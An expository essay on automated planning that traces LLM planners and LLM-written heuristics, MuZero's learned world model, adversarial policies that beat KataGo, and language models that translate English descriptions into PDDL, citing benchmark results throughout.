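In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks that required finding particular blocks buried in separate towers and stacking them into a new one. LAMA began to fail or return needlessly long plans at about 25 target blocks. Gemini found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100.

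The shortest plan for such a task follows a formula. Moving a block out of the way takes two steps, and so does moving a target block onto the new tower. The lowest target block is already on the table and stays there. If three target blocks have four, two and five blocks on top of them, the planner must clear 11 blocks and then move two targets, which takes 22 + 4 = 26 steps. This procedure solves a task of any size without search. LAMA instead searches among an enormous number of arrangements using general heuristics. Gemini's reasoning text suggests that it carried out the procedure block by block.

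Most of the model's valid plans were longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues write that when the model succeeded, it stayed on the optimal line, but they also report that it solved about 58% of the tasks in this set and only 21% optimally. When they put two target blocks in each tower, which breaks the simple procedure, the model again solved about 58% of the tasks, but it found an optimal plan for only 10% of all tasks. They also gave the optimal planner in their comparison only 60 seconds per task instead of the competition's 30 minutes. A similar limit on LAMA would explain part of its poor showing. With 30 minutes, LAMA had solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks than GPT-5 had.

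Newer models still perform unevenly. *MindTopo* (2026) uses puzzles about knots, enclosures and other spatial relations instead of PDDL. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning puzzles, by far the best result among the main models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten every planner on the PDDL tasks, averaged 4.2%. Skill at planning from a written list of facts evidently does not guarantee skill at spatial planning.

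### Language models that write the heuristic

A language model can also put its knowledge of a domain into a heuristic, a function that guides the search. Specialists have long been able to write heuristics for a single domain by hand, but that is still knowledge engineering. Corrêa and colleagues instead gave language models a domain's PDDL file, two example tasks, and sample heuristics for other domains, and asked for a heuristic as a Python function. They repeated the request 25 times, ran the resulting functions on small training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most.

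DeepSeek R1's short function for Blocksworld adds one for every misplaced block, plus two for each block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others contributes seven. The function can overestimate because it counts some blocks twice when two misplaced blocks are in the same tower. For Spanner, R1's function assigns a separate spanner to each nut, a requirement that delete relaxation misses. It solved 70 of 90 tasks, where the standard heuristics had solved 30.

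| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| FF | Python | 243 |
| six standard heuristics | C++ | 294 to 324 |
| best previous learned heuristic | C++ | 371 |
| written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

The last row is more impressive because the Python planner was a slow teaching program. All the experiments together cost about $7 in model fees. R1's heuristics did worse than FF on Floortile, where they solved four of the 90 tasks and FF solved ten in the same Python planner.

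This division of labour avoids the main weakness of asking a model for the plan, which is that the plan may be invalid. The planner still applies the written operators and checks the written goal, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but cannot make it return a plan that violates them. A person can also read the heuristic. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) takes the same approach in Rust and needs no calls to the language model during the search.

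Language models do not reliably produce usable code. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) extends the method to planners that use recipes. Heuristics from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved 148 of 180 tasks. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were run on all six domains but produced code that passed a basic loading check in only one.

For optimal planning, a heuristic must be admissible, which means that it never overestimates the remaining cost. Otherwise the search may discard the lowest-cost plan. R1's Blocksworld function is not admissible. *LeanPlan* (2026) has GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof of admissibility, which a program then checks. On 900 tasks from the 2023 learning track, it solved 281, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. On 270 tasks from three domains that had never been public, it solved 67, compared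 with 51 for Scorpion.

Roughly 70% of the tasks in both sets remained unsolved, so optimal planning still runs out of time on most problems. Like any planner's guarantee, these proofs hold only for the operators as written.

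## AlphaGo to MuZero: learning the model and keeping the search

Programs that play chess and Go work much like the planners in the competition. They search ahead from the current position and use an evaluation function, the counterpart of a planner's heuristic, to estimate how good each position is. Between 1997 and 2019, developers replaced the hand-written parts of these programs with learned ones, a few at a time, but kept the search and the rule for scoring a finished game.

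### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It examined more than 100 million positions a second. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file, and assigned each a value. IBM's engineers, advised by grandmasters, set most of these values by hand. This was knowledge engineering, like DEC's work on XCON, but the rules of chess stay the same from year to year.

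The same method failed in Go. A Go player chooses from about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and even strong players find it hard to say what makes a position good. In 2014 the best Go programs still played at amateur level.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from examples how to evaluate positions. Its developers first trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, on about 30 million positions from games between people. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and a second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from games of this kind. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). People still supplied the human games, the rules and some hand-designed inputs, such as whether a particular zigzag chase would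 capture a stone.

AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, needed neither the human games nor those inputs. It began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, it won 155 and lost six, although it examined about 60,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their evaluation in 2020 and deleted the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2024.

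AlphaZero's developers still had to program the rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) lists three ways AlphaZero's search used them: to compute the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. The rules served the same purpose as a planner's operators, so AlphaZero had a complete and exact world model written by hand. MuZero, the program the paper introduces, learns a replacement for all three uses of the rules.

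| Program | World model | Evaluation | Human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | written rules | mostly hand-tuned | used for openings |
| AlphaGo (2016) | written rules | learned | about 30 million positions |
| AlphaZero (2017) | written rules | learned | none |
| MuZero (2019) | learned | learned | none |

### How MuZero looks ahead

MuZero has three functions, which are neural networks trained together. In Go, they work like this:

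```
s0      = h(recent board positions)    representation: encode the present
r1, s1  = g(s0, a1)                    dynamics: apply move a1
p1, v1  = f(s1)                        prediction: evaluate the result
```

The hidden states s0 and s1 are long lists of numbers. Given s0 and a move, the dynamics function *g* outputs the immediate reward r1 and the next hidden state, s1. From s1, the prediction function outputs p1, a probability for each possible next move, and v1, the expected final result. To look two moves ahead, the program applies *g* again, to s1 and a second move, without computing what the board would look like.

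The program uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out 800 continuations, called simulations, before each move in a board game. A simulation starts from s0 and follows moves the search has already tried until it reaches a new one. There the program calls *g* and *f* once each, and it adds the resulting estimate to the running average of every move along the way. At each step it follows the move with the highest score:

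```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))
```

Q(a) is the average result of move *a* so far, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and *c* is a factor of about 1.25. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 70 times, with an average result of 0.52, and B 30 times, with an average of 0.60. A scores 0.52 + 0.14 = 0.66 and B scores 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68, so the next simulation tries B, because its better average now outweighs the network's preference for A.

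Training uses these corrections. MuZero plays games against itself, and the training program picks positions from those games. From each position, it applies *g* five times, using the moves actually played. It then adjusts the network so that the predicted reward more closely matches the real reward, the predicted value matches the game's result, and the predicted probabilities match how often the search tried each move. In the example, the network would learn to give B a probability above 0.2.

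MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go, with a smaller network, and matched it in chess and shogi. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, for which AlphaZero's method would have needed a simulator. Its median Atari score was about 20 times that of human testers, after training on 20 billion frames per game, roughly ten years of continuous play. A version that reused old experience needed only 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of play, and reached a median of about seven times the human score.

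People still designed the networks and the search method, and chose how many past positions MuZero received as input. In chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues raised this number to 100 so that MuZero could predict draws correctly. MuZero also received a list of legal moves for the current position, but not for positions in its search. A conventional program containing all the rules refereed every training game, so MuZero worked without written rules only in its own planning.

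### States that nobody can name

The numbers in MuZero's hidden states have no set meanings, unlike a planner's facts, such as `(at truck1 paris)`, because training never compares them with anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition from one state to the next has no target of its own, while the reward, value and policy predictions do.

The network can therefore discard anything that does not affect those predictions. If a corner of the Go board is settled, the hidden state need not record which stones are in it. The training also does not determine how the state encodes what it keeps. Reordering the numbers in every hidden state in the same way, and adjusting the networks' weights to match, would leave the play exactly the same. No number has to represent a black stone in the centre or any other concept that people have a word for.

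This largely avoids the frame problem, since MuZero does not predict stones at all. But nobody can check the model by reading it, the way an engineer might notice a missing precondition in an operator. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) therefore added a training objective that lets researchers turn hidden states back into pictures of the game. The pictures became less accurate further into the search.

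### Reward as an explicit goal

In Go, the referee program gives MuZero +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. This reward is a form of explicit goal that anyone can read and a programmer can change in a line or two. But it affects play only through training.

Suppose the owner of a trained MuZero wants to count only wins by at least 20 points. The value function learned to predict wins of any size, so until retrained it would rate a safe half-point win as highly as a large one. The dynamics function may need retraining too, because training didn't require its hidden states to track the margin. AlphaZero's networks would also need retraining, but its written rules would still be correct. The delivery planner would need only a new goal.

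Giving the network its goal as an input can reduce this problem, as with the destination in the delivery example. KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, takes as inputs the scoring rules and the number of points White gets for moving second, so users can change these within the range it trained on without retraining it. Some robots similarly receive their goal as an image.

The reward guides MuZero's play only to the extent that its learned predictions are accurate. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the rules to determine who won. MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game and always relies on the predicted value. Its goal is therefore explicit only in the training set-up.

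### Poor predictions for unfamiliar play

The accuracy of MuZero's model depends on the plan, whereas a hand-written operator for driving is equally accurate in a sensible plan and a silly one. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

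Predictions one or two steps ahead were accurate, but errors grew with each further step, even when the agent followed its own policy. Errors were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. Models from early in training also gave inaccurate predictions for the better strategies the same agent found later, and this was clear in the pole and spacecraft tasks. This limits what search can discover, because search won't favor a good strategy if the model doesn't predict high rewards for it.

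He and colleagues tested this by removing the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. Such a search could still find good actions with an exact model, but with the learned model it worked to some degree on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. The policy network therefore also keeps the search among actions for which the model is reliable. To isolate the model, these tests also replaced the value network with random continuations, so they understate the strength of the complete program.

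*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) gives a theoretical reason for the pattern. It proves that, under a mild assumption, reducing MuZero's training error also makes the model better at predicting values. The proof covers only the policy that generated the training data.

Schrittwieser and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in Go. They gave MuZero 10 seconds per move, about 100 times what it had in training, and it gained as much from the extra time as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. In Atari games, more search hardly helped beyond about 100 simulations. Go may suit a learned model better because MuZero trained on millions of games with simple, fixed rules, and because the policy network kept the search close to familiar play. None of these experiments shows that MuZero can find a plan unlike any it has seen, as classical planners routinely do.

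### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation for this succession of programs comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of learning from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that exploit computing power have proved the most effective by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who build in their own knowledge gain at first, he argues, but their programs then stop improving and get in the way of methods that scale. He names two methods that scale, search and learning, and takes his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Lenat took the opposite approach with Cyc, which relied on hand-coded knowledge.

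Rodney Brooks, whose laboratory built the can-collecting robot Herbert, replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that Sutton's examples depend heavily on human ingenuity. For instance, people designed the structure of image-recognition networks so that an object counts as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also objected to the cost of replacing human design with computing, and doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

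The game programs mostly support Sutton. The Go program became much stronger when it trained without human games, and it was no weaker when it had to learn without being given the rules. The programs kept search, which Sutton also recommends. Deep Blue fits his argument less well. He presents it as a victory for massive search over human understanding of chess, which is fair as a comparison with its rivals, but it also depended on thousands of hand-set numbers.

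KataGo is better evidence for Brooks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo's developer improved the network and the training and put back some hand-designed inputs, including one for the zigzag chase. Together these changes made training several orders of magnitude more efficient than in earlier open programs. Sutton could reply that more computing will eventually make such inputs unnecessary, but they were still worth adding for a developer with a limited budget.

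The lesson explains the decline of hand-written knowledge but not of explicit goals. Every program in the series needed a written rule for who had won, and the learning would have had no direction without it. Games are also an unusually good case because their rules fit on a few pages, so writing the world model was never the hard part, and a computer can play millions of games and score each one exactly. Nobody had a comparable way to score Cyc's assertions about everyday life. The economist Brad DeLong accepts the lesson and asks, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), which problems are enough like search and learning for it to apply. The answer seems to depend largely on whether results can be scored quickly and exactly.

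Sutton does not regard language models as a clear example of his lesson. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that they use massive computing but also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also denied that predicting the next word is a real goal, since the prediction is not meant to change anything in the world. This objection applies better to models trained only on text than to more recent ones, which developers also train with rewards for solving problems and completing tasks.

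### Beating KataGo by playing badly

KataGo is far stronger than any person. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He said before the match that winning an even game was currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

Wang and colleagues nevertheless found a way to beat KataGo in almost every game. They trained an adversary program that played only against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no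 longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

The researchers trained a new adversary against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, which is well above human strength. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

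The adversary loses to amateurs. But one of Wang's co-authors, a strong player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. KataGo soon beat the original adversary, but further training of the adversary restored many of its wins. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the win rate of an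 adversary trained or adapted to beat each version.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, not trained on rings | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo 2022, not trained on rings | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
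| KataGo May 2024, trained on rings | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Defending against a known attack was easy, but each defended program lost to a new variant of the ring, even though people find the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. They suspect that playing only against copies of itself leaves gaps in what a program learns.

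Learned systems can therefore be brittle too, although KataGo's brittleness takes a different form. MYCIN failed on cholera because nobody had given it a rule about fluids. KataGo had the complete rules of Go, exact information about the board and a deep search, and it still misjudged positions that a novice can learn to handle. Its failures are also much rarer in ordinary use. People played against KataGo for about three years without reporting the ring weakness, whereas XCON's faults showed up in everyday orders.

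Repairing KataGo was harder. One hand-written rule ended the passing trick because Wang and colleagues could state exactly what KataGo was doing wrong. For the ring, they could trace part of the error to a few groups of units in one layer of the network, but they still did not know what to change. KataGo's developer could only add more examples.

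## Language models that write the planning model

MuZero's learned world model consists of numbers that nobody can read. A language model can instead write a world model in PDDL, and an engineer can then read and correct each operator. A language model in this role, called a formalizer, translates an English description into a problem file, a domain file or both, and a classical planner then searches for a plan. If the translation is right, this saves much of the knowledge engineering and keeps the planner's guarantee that its plan reaches the goal. Checking that the translation is right is much harder than checking that the planner can use it.

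### From a description to a working plan

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of one run of its formalizer. The task is to use a robot arm to sort four coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. There are five pegs. The red ring is already in place, the green ring is on the yellow peg, the yellow ring is on the blue peg, and the pink ring is on the green peg. The English description gives these positions and briefly describes three actions, move, pick and place. It contains no predicates, preconditions or effects.

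PDDLCoder runs a language model in a loop of up to 50 rounds. In each round the model chooses a tool: it can create, read or edit a PDDL file, check the syntax, run the planner, or ask for comments on a plan. In this run it began by writing both files. Its operator for picking up a ring amounted to this:

```
pick(r, p)       take ring r off peg p
  precondition:  arm at p, hand empty, r on p
  effect:        holding r; hand no longer empty; r no longer on p
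```

The syntax check found no errors, and the planner returned an 11-step plan. The plan put the yellow ring on top of the green ring on the yellow peg, then pulled the green ring out from underneath.

Neither program could detect the mistake, because every step was legal in the written model. PDDLCoder found it by sending the plan to a critic, which is another prompt to a language model, and the critic replied that the gripper would take the top ring. The critic receives the English description and the plan but not the PDDL files, so that it judges the plan by what rings and grippers can do rather than by the operators.

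The formalizer then added a predicate for an empty peg and made it a precondition for placing a ring. The new plan moved the pink ring first, then the green, then the yellow. It took 15 steps, three of them detours, because PDDLCoder accepts the first plan the planner finds. The critic approved it after 12 rounds. Given another prompt, a language model translated the plan into the simulator's simpler commands, and the plan worked in the simulator.

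The repaired model is still wrong because it forbids stacking, which the task never did. That does no harm here, because one peg is free. But if there were five rings on five pegs, all in the wrong places, the arm could pick up a ring but could only put it back where it came from. The planner would report that the task was impossible, although a person could solve it by briefly stacking two rings.

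### From hand-written operators to human corrections

Early formalizers did much less. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) assumed that an expert had written the domain file and that someone had supplied one simple example problem, both in English and as a problem file. GPT-4 then wrote the problem file for a new task, a planner solved it, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English.

The method solved no tasks in the tests without the worked example. When GPT-4 wrote a block-stacking problem without one, it used a predicate that the domain did not contain and forgot to state that one block was on the table. With the example, the method found valid plans for 97 of 140 tasks from seven competition domains, compared with 24 when GPT-4 planned directly. Most of the remaining failures came from missing facts about the starting state. The method solved no Floortile tasks, partly because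 GPT-4's problem descriptions left the tiles disconnected.

LLM+P saves little knowledge engineering, since an expert still writes the operators. In the delivery example, it mainly spares the dispatcher from writing the problem file.

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write the operators too. They gave it a short description of each action, and it wrote the preconditions and effects, inventing predicates as it needed them and explaining each one in English. It then went through all the actions a second time, because a predicate invented for a late action can matter to an early one. For example, GPT-4 might not add a predicate for whether a cupboard is open until it reaches the action of opening one.

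This produced 41 operators for three domains: a household robot, parcel logistics and changing a tyre. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, mostly missing preconditions and effects. One operator, for picking up an object from a piece of furniture, did not check whether something else was on top of the object, although GPT-4 already had a predicate for stacked objects.

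The researchers described the factual errors to GPT-4 in English, explaining, for instance, that a mashed item can no longer be picked up. GPT-4 corrected all 56 errors after 59 messages. With the corrected operators, a planner solved 95% of the household tasks and all the logistics tasks. GPT-4 planning alone solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the logistics tasks. GPT-3.5 had made more than 350 errors and could not correct them all.

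Guan and colleagues argue that people's time is better spent correcting the planning model than correcting plans, because a corrected operator stays correct, while a language model tends to repeat a mistake in slightly different situations. However, the people who found the errors were trained in PDDL. GPT-4 could translate the operators into English for other users, but the experiment did not test whether those users would notice a missing condition.

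### PDDLCoder's results

PDDLCoder, published in August 2026, works without human corrections. To test it, Laule and colleagues built NL-pddlgym, a benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains. The benchmark runs each plan in a simulator and counts it as a success only if every action is possible and the goal holds at the end. The team reserved 106 problems in four domains for testing. Three of these domains are familiar planning problems (the Towers of Hanoi, lifts, and scheduling satellite observations), and the fourth, the Ring and Peg task described above, was new.

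All the methods in the table used the same language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. NL2Plan and VML_PDDL are earlier formalizers. The last two rows show direct planning, in which the language model writes the plan itself, either after reasoning step by step or by checking and revising its own draft.

| Method | Lifts (20) | Hanoi (20) | Ring and Peg (30) | Satellites (36) | All (106) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
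| PDDLCoder | 18 | 15 | 28 | 34 | 95 (89.6%) |
| NL2Plan | 14 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL | 15 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 37 (34.9%) |
| Direct, step by step | 18 | 12 | 29 | 20 | 79 (74.5%) |
| Direct, self-checking | 16 | 8 | 25 | 25 | 74 (69.8%) |

The earlier formalizers did worse than direct planning. NL2Plan often wrote operators that used undefined predicates, and it asked for comments on its plan only once. A poor translation therefore hurts results more than the planner's perfect search helps them. PDDLCoder's lead over direct planning comes almost entirely from the satellite and Hanoi problems. Step-by-step planning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, sometimes because the model declined to write out such a long plan.

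The size of PDDLCoder's lead is uncertain, partly because Laule and colleagues adapted the earlier methods themselves and ran each combination once. DeepSeek v4 Flash had also written most of the English problem descriptions, which may have made them easier for it to translate. With another language model, Gemma 4 31b, PDDLCoder solved 65 problems and NL2Plan solved 61. With Llama 4 Scout, PDDLCoder solved none, mostly because it could not write valid PDDL.

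### What each tool contributes

Laule and colleagues also removed parts of PDDLCoder and ran it again with DeepSeek v4 Flash:

| Version | Invalid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in simulator | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Critic sees the untranslated plan | 7 | 1 | 11 | 87 |
| No critic | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| No critic, syntax checker or planner | 12 | 7 | 19 | 68 |
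| All tools, in a fixed order | 19 | 2 | 25 | 60 |

Adding the syntax checker and the planner raised the number of solved problems from 68 to 73, and adding the critic raised it to 95. Without the critic, PDDLCoder produced plans for 101 problems, but 28 of those plans failed in the simulator. It also solved only 12 Ring and Peg problems, compared with 28 with the critic, presumably because it kept pulling rings from the bottom of a stack.

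The version with a fixed order of steps had the same tools but did worst. This suggests that letting the model decide what to fix next helps, though the two versions also had different step limits. Small differences may be chance, such as PDDLCoder solving two more Hanoi problems without the critic than with it.

A model with too few preconditions lets the planner accept more plans, including some that would fail in the world. The 28 failures are examples of this. The critic's knowledge of rings came from the same language model that had left the condition out. XCON's experts had likewise left out knowledge that they remembered when they saw a wrong configuration.

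### Repair can make a model solvable without making it right

Several 2026 studies measure the gap between a usable planning model and a correct one. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini a correct domain file and asked it to write problem files. Their system accepted a file only if it parsed, matched the domain's predicates and types, led to a plan that the validator VAL confirmed, and satisfied a critic. If a file failed, GPT-4.1 mini received the diagnosis and had up to two more attempts.

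The researchers then compared the files with reference files that people had prepared and the system never saw, ignoring the names of objects. On tasks involving time or quantities, the system accepted 73% of the files when the prompt included a worked example, but only 7% matched the reference. A file that didn't match could still be correct, because there can be several good ways to describe a task. But the repairs sometimes undid correct work. In three delivery and satellite domains, when the prompt had no worked example, 67% of the files matched the reference at the first attempt and 57% after repair.

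Rosa and colleagues tested the critic by checking 24 files by hand, and its verdict matched theirs in 13 cases. It accepted 12 files, three of which were unfaithful to the description, and rejected 12, eight of which were faithful. This is little better than chance, although the sample is small. PDDLCoder's critic was much more useful, perhaps because it used a stronger language model, or because an impossible step in a plan is easier to spot than a missing line in a file.

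Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, put the planner itself in the repair loop. When a file could not be parsed or solved, their system turned the error log into instructions for a small edit. They also supplied the domain file, and they generated their task descriptions from the correct problem file using fixed templates. Among the files that parsed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate was 9.7% before training, 80.1% after training on examples, and 80.7% when up to five rounds of repair were added, so nearly all the gain came from training.

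Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem whose file omits a connection between two places. No truck can move, so the planner finds no plan, and the repair adds the missing connection. This is right if the formalizer left out the road by mistake. If the road is closed, the same repair would add a connection that doesn't exist, and the plan would route the truck along it. Some problems correctly have no solution, and a loop that stops when it finds a plan is biased against that result.

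A better check compares behaviour. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, scored generated domain files against correct ones like this:

```
score = ½ × (share of the correct model's plans that work in the generated model
           + share of the generated model's plans that work in the correct model)
```

The score is the average of two shares, the share of correct plans that work in the generated model and the share of the generated model's plans that work in the correct one. Too many preconditions lower the first share, and too few lower the second. If all the correct plans work in the generated model but only a quarter of the generated model's plans work in the correct one, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.25), or 62.5%.

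The system improved each draft of the planning model with two kinds of feedback: that a plan known to be correct failed in the draft, or that a plan from the draft lacked a step that every correct plan needs. It tried several of these messages and continued from the most promising drafts. Across eight domains, GPT-5 mini's average score rose from 54% without feedback to 71% with both kinds and this search. Choosing the messages at random gave 67%.

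With both kinds of feedback and the search, GPT-5 mini wrote a planning model with a perfect score at least once for each of the eight domains. Overall, 34 of 160 runs produced a perfect score, compared with 17 without feedback. An engineer without a correct model to compare them with would not know which drafts were perfect.

The feedback also came from a correct model, which is what the engineer is trying to obtain. A company might use records of past deliveries as the plans known to work, but these would reveal only preconditions that are too strict. They can't expose a missing precondition, because a successful delivery still works in a model without it. Finding the omission requires a person or system that knows what the draft wrongly allows.

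### Requests that the vocabulary cannot express

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) studied only the translation of goals. They work for Filuta AI, which uses planning to test video games. An expert writes the domain file once for each game, and the starting state comes from the game itself, but every test needs its own goal. The testers who describe these goals usually don't know PDDL.

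Employees of the company wrote 90 goals in ordinary English for eight domains, four of them modelled on video games. Only half could be stated in the domain's predicates. The language models were prompted to reply that a goal could not be expressed if it was ambiguous or the domain lacked the predicates for it.

Six models from 2025, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the right kind of answer for 92% to 96% of the goals. Each also wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 requests that could not be expressed in PDDL. An earlier prompt, which gave no examples of why a goal might be inexpressible, led to many more of these errors.

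In the delivery example, a customer might ask for a package to be in London by Tuesday. The domain has no predicate for dates, so a formalizer that outputs `(at package1 london)` has written a valid goal that people can read and edit, but has dropped the deadline. The planner will treat that goal as binding and achieve it, and VAL will confirm the result, but the package may arrive on Thursday.

Guan and colleagues deliberately included instructions in their household tests that their predicates could not express, such as doing things in a certain order. GPT-4's own plans always kept to the order, even when other steps were impossible. A planner can follow such an instruction only if somebody adds predicates that record what has already happened. The planner also did odd things that no goal prohibited, such as leaving a knife on a toaster, which GPT-4 rarely did.

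A formalizer that also writes the domain file can define any predicate it needs, but it may define one incorrectly. If asked for a package that arrives dry, it could define a predicate `dry` and make it an effect of unloading. The goal would then look right, but every delivery would satisfy it, even if rain had soaked the package.

The person who made the request therefore has to check that the goal covers each condition in the request, and that the actions modeled as achieving those conditions would achieve them in reality. The goal also has to include anything the requester takes for granted, such as leaving the paycheck at home. When a formalizer refuses, somebody has to check the reason, because five of the six models that Balyo and colleagues tested sometimes refused, or otherwise failed to translate, goals that the domain could express. The study did not assess the models' explanations.

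### Has the cost of knowledge fallen?

Writing operators now takes much less human input. Guan and colleagues obtained 41 of them from short descriptions and 59 messages, and PDDLCoder needs no messages. The remaining work is mostly verification, which is harder to reduce because a reviewer has to notice what is missing. Guan and colleagues counted messages rather than hours, and Balyo and colleagues timed the language models (between 1.6 and 15.8 seconds per goal) but not the testers, so neither study shows how much working time a formalizer saves.

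The benchmarks also start each task from a fresh description, whereas DEC's largest expense was changing XCON's rules year after year. A formalizer could draft such changes too, but somebody would have to check each one against the rest of the model. Filuta AI avoids most of this work because an expert revises the domain only after a major change to the game. Its system is the closest of these cases to commercial use, though the study measured the accuracy of translations, not the results of real tests.

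The qualification problem has returned in a milder form. GPT-4 and DeepSeek left out conditions that anybody could name, such as that an object can't be moved while something is on top of it. Language models have learned many such conditions, and a critic can identify some of them by examining a plan, but only those the plan violates. The ring model passed because its plan was fine, and the ban on stacking would have shown up only with more rings.

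Formalizers also look better on familiar domains. GPT-4 made one error for every 27 parameters and conditions in Guan and colleagues' two competition domains, and one for every five in the household domain, which was new and had stricter physical rules. In Oswald and colleagues' tests without feedback, GPT-5 mini scored 80% and 72% on two classic competition domains, but 40% to 42% on three domains that the researchers had designed. PDDLCoder scored 28 out of 30 on Ring and Peg, which is evidence against pure recall, but that domain is very simple.

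Problem size is less of a limitation than it was, since some of PDDLCoder's test problems needed plans of several hundred steps. Observation is a greater limitation. Guan and colleagues assumed that the robot knew the position of every object and perceived without error. Laule and colleagues also restricted their work to problems in which everything is known and every action has one outcome. Most of the descriptions list objects and facts much as a problem file does, whereas a real customer rarely explains which pairs of cities have a road between them.

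### Is the formal step still needed?

Kambhampati, who proposed pairing a language model with external checkers, was also one of Guan's co-authors. He argues that language models have absorbed a great deal of knowledge about actions but are bad at the search that turns it into a correct plan, so they should supply the knowledge and leave searching or checking to programs with correctness guarantees. In the 2023 experiments, sending VAL's error messages back to GPT-4 raised its success from 15% to 48% on household tasks and from zero to 33% on logistics, but GPT-4 often got stuck repeating the same plan. Giving the same operators to a planner worked far better.

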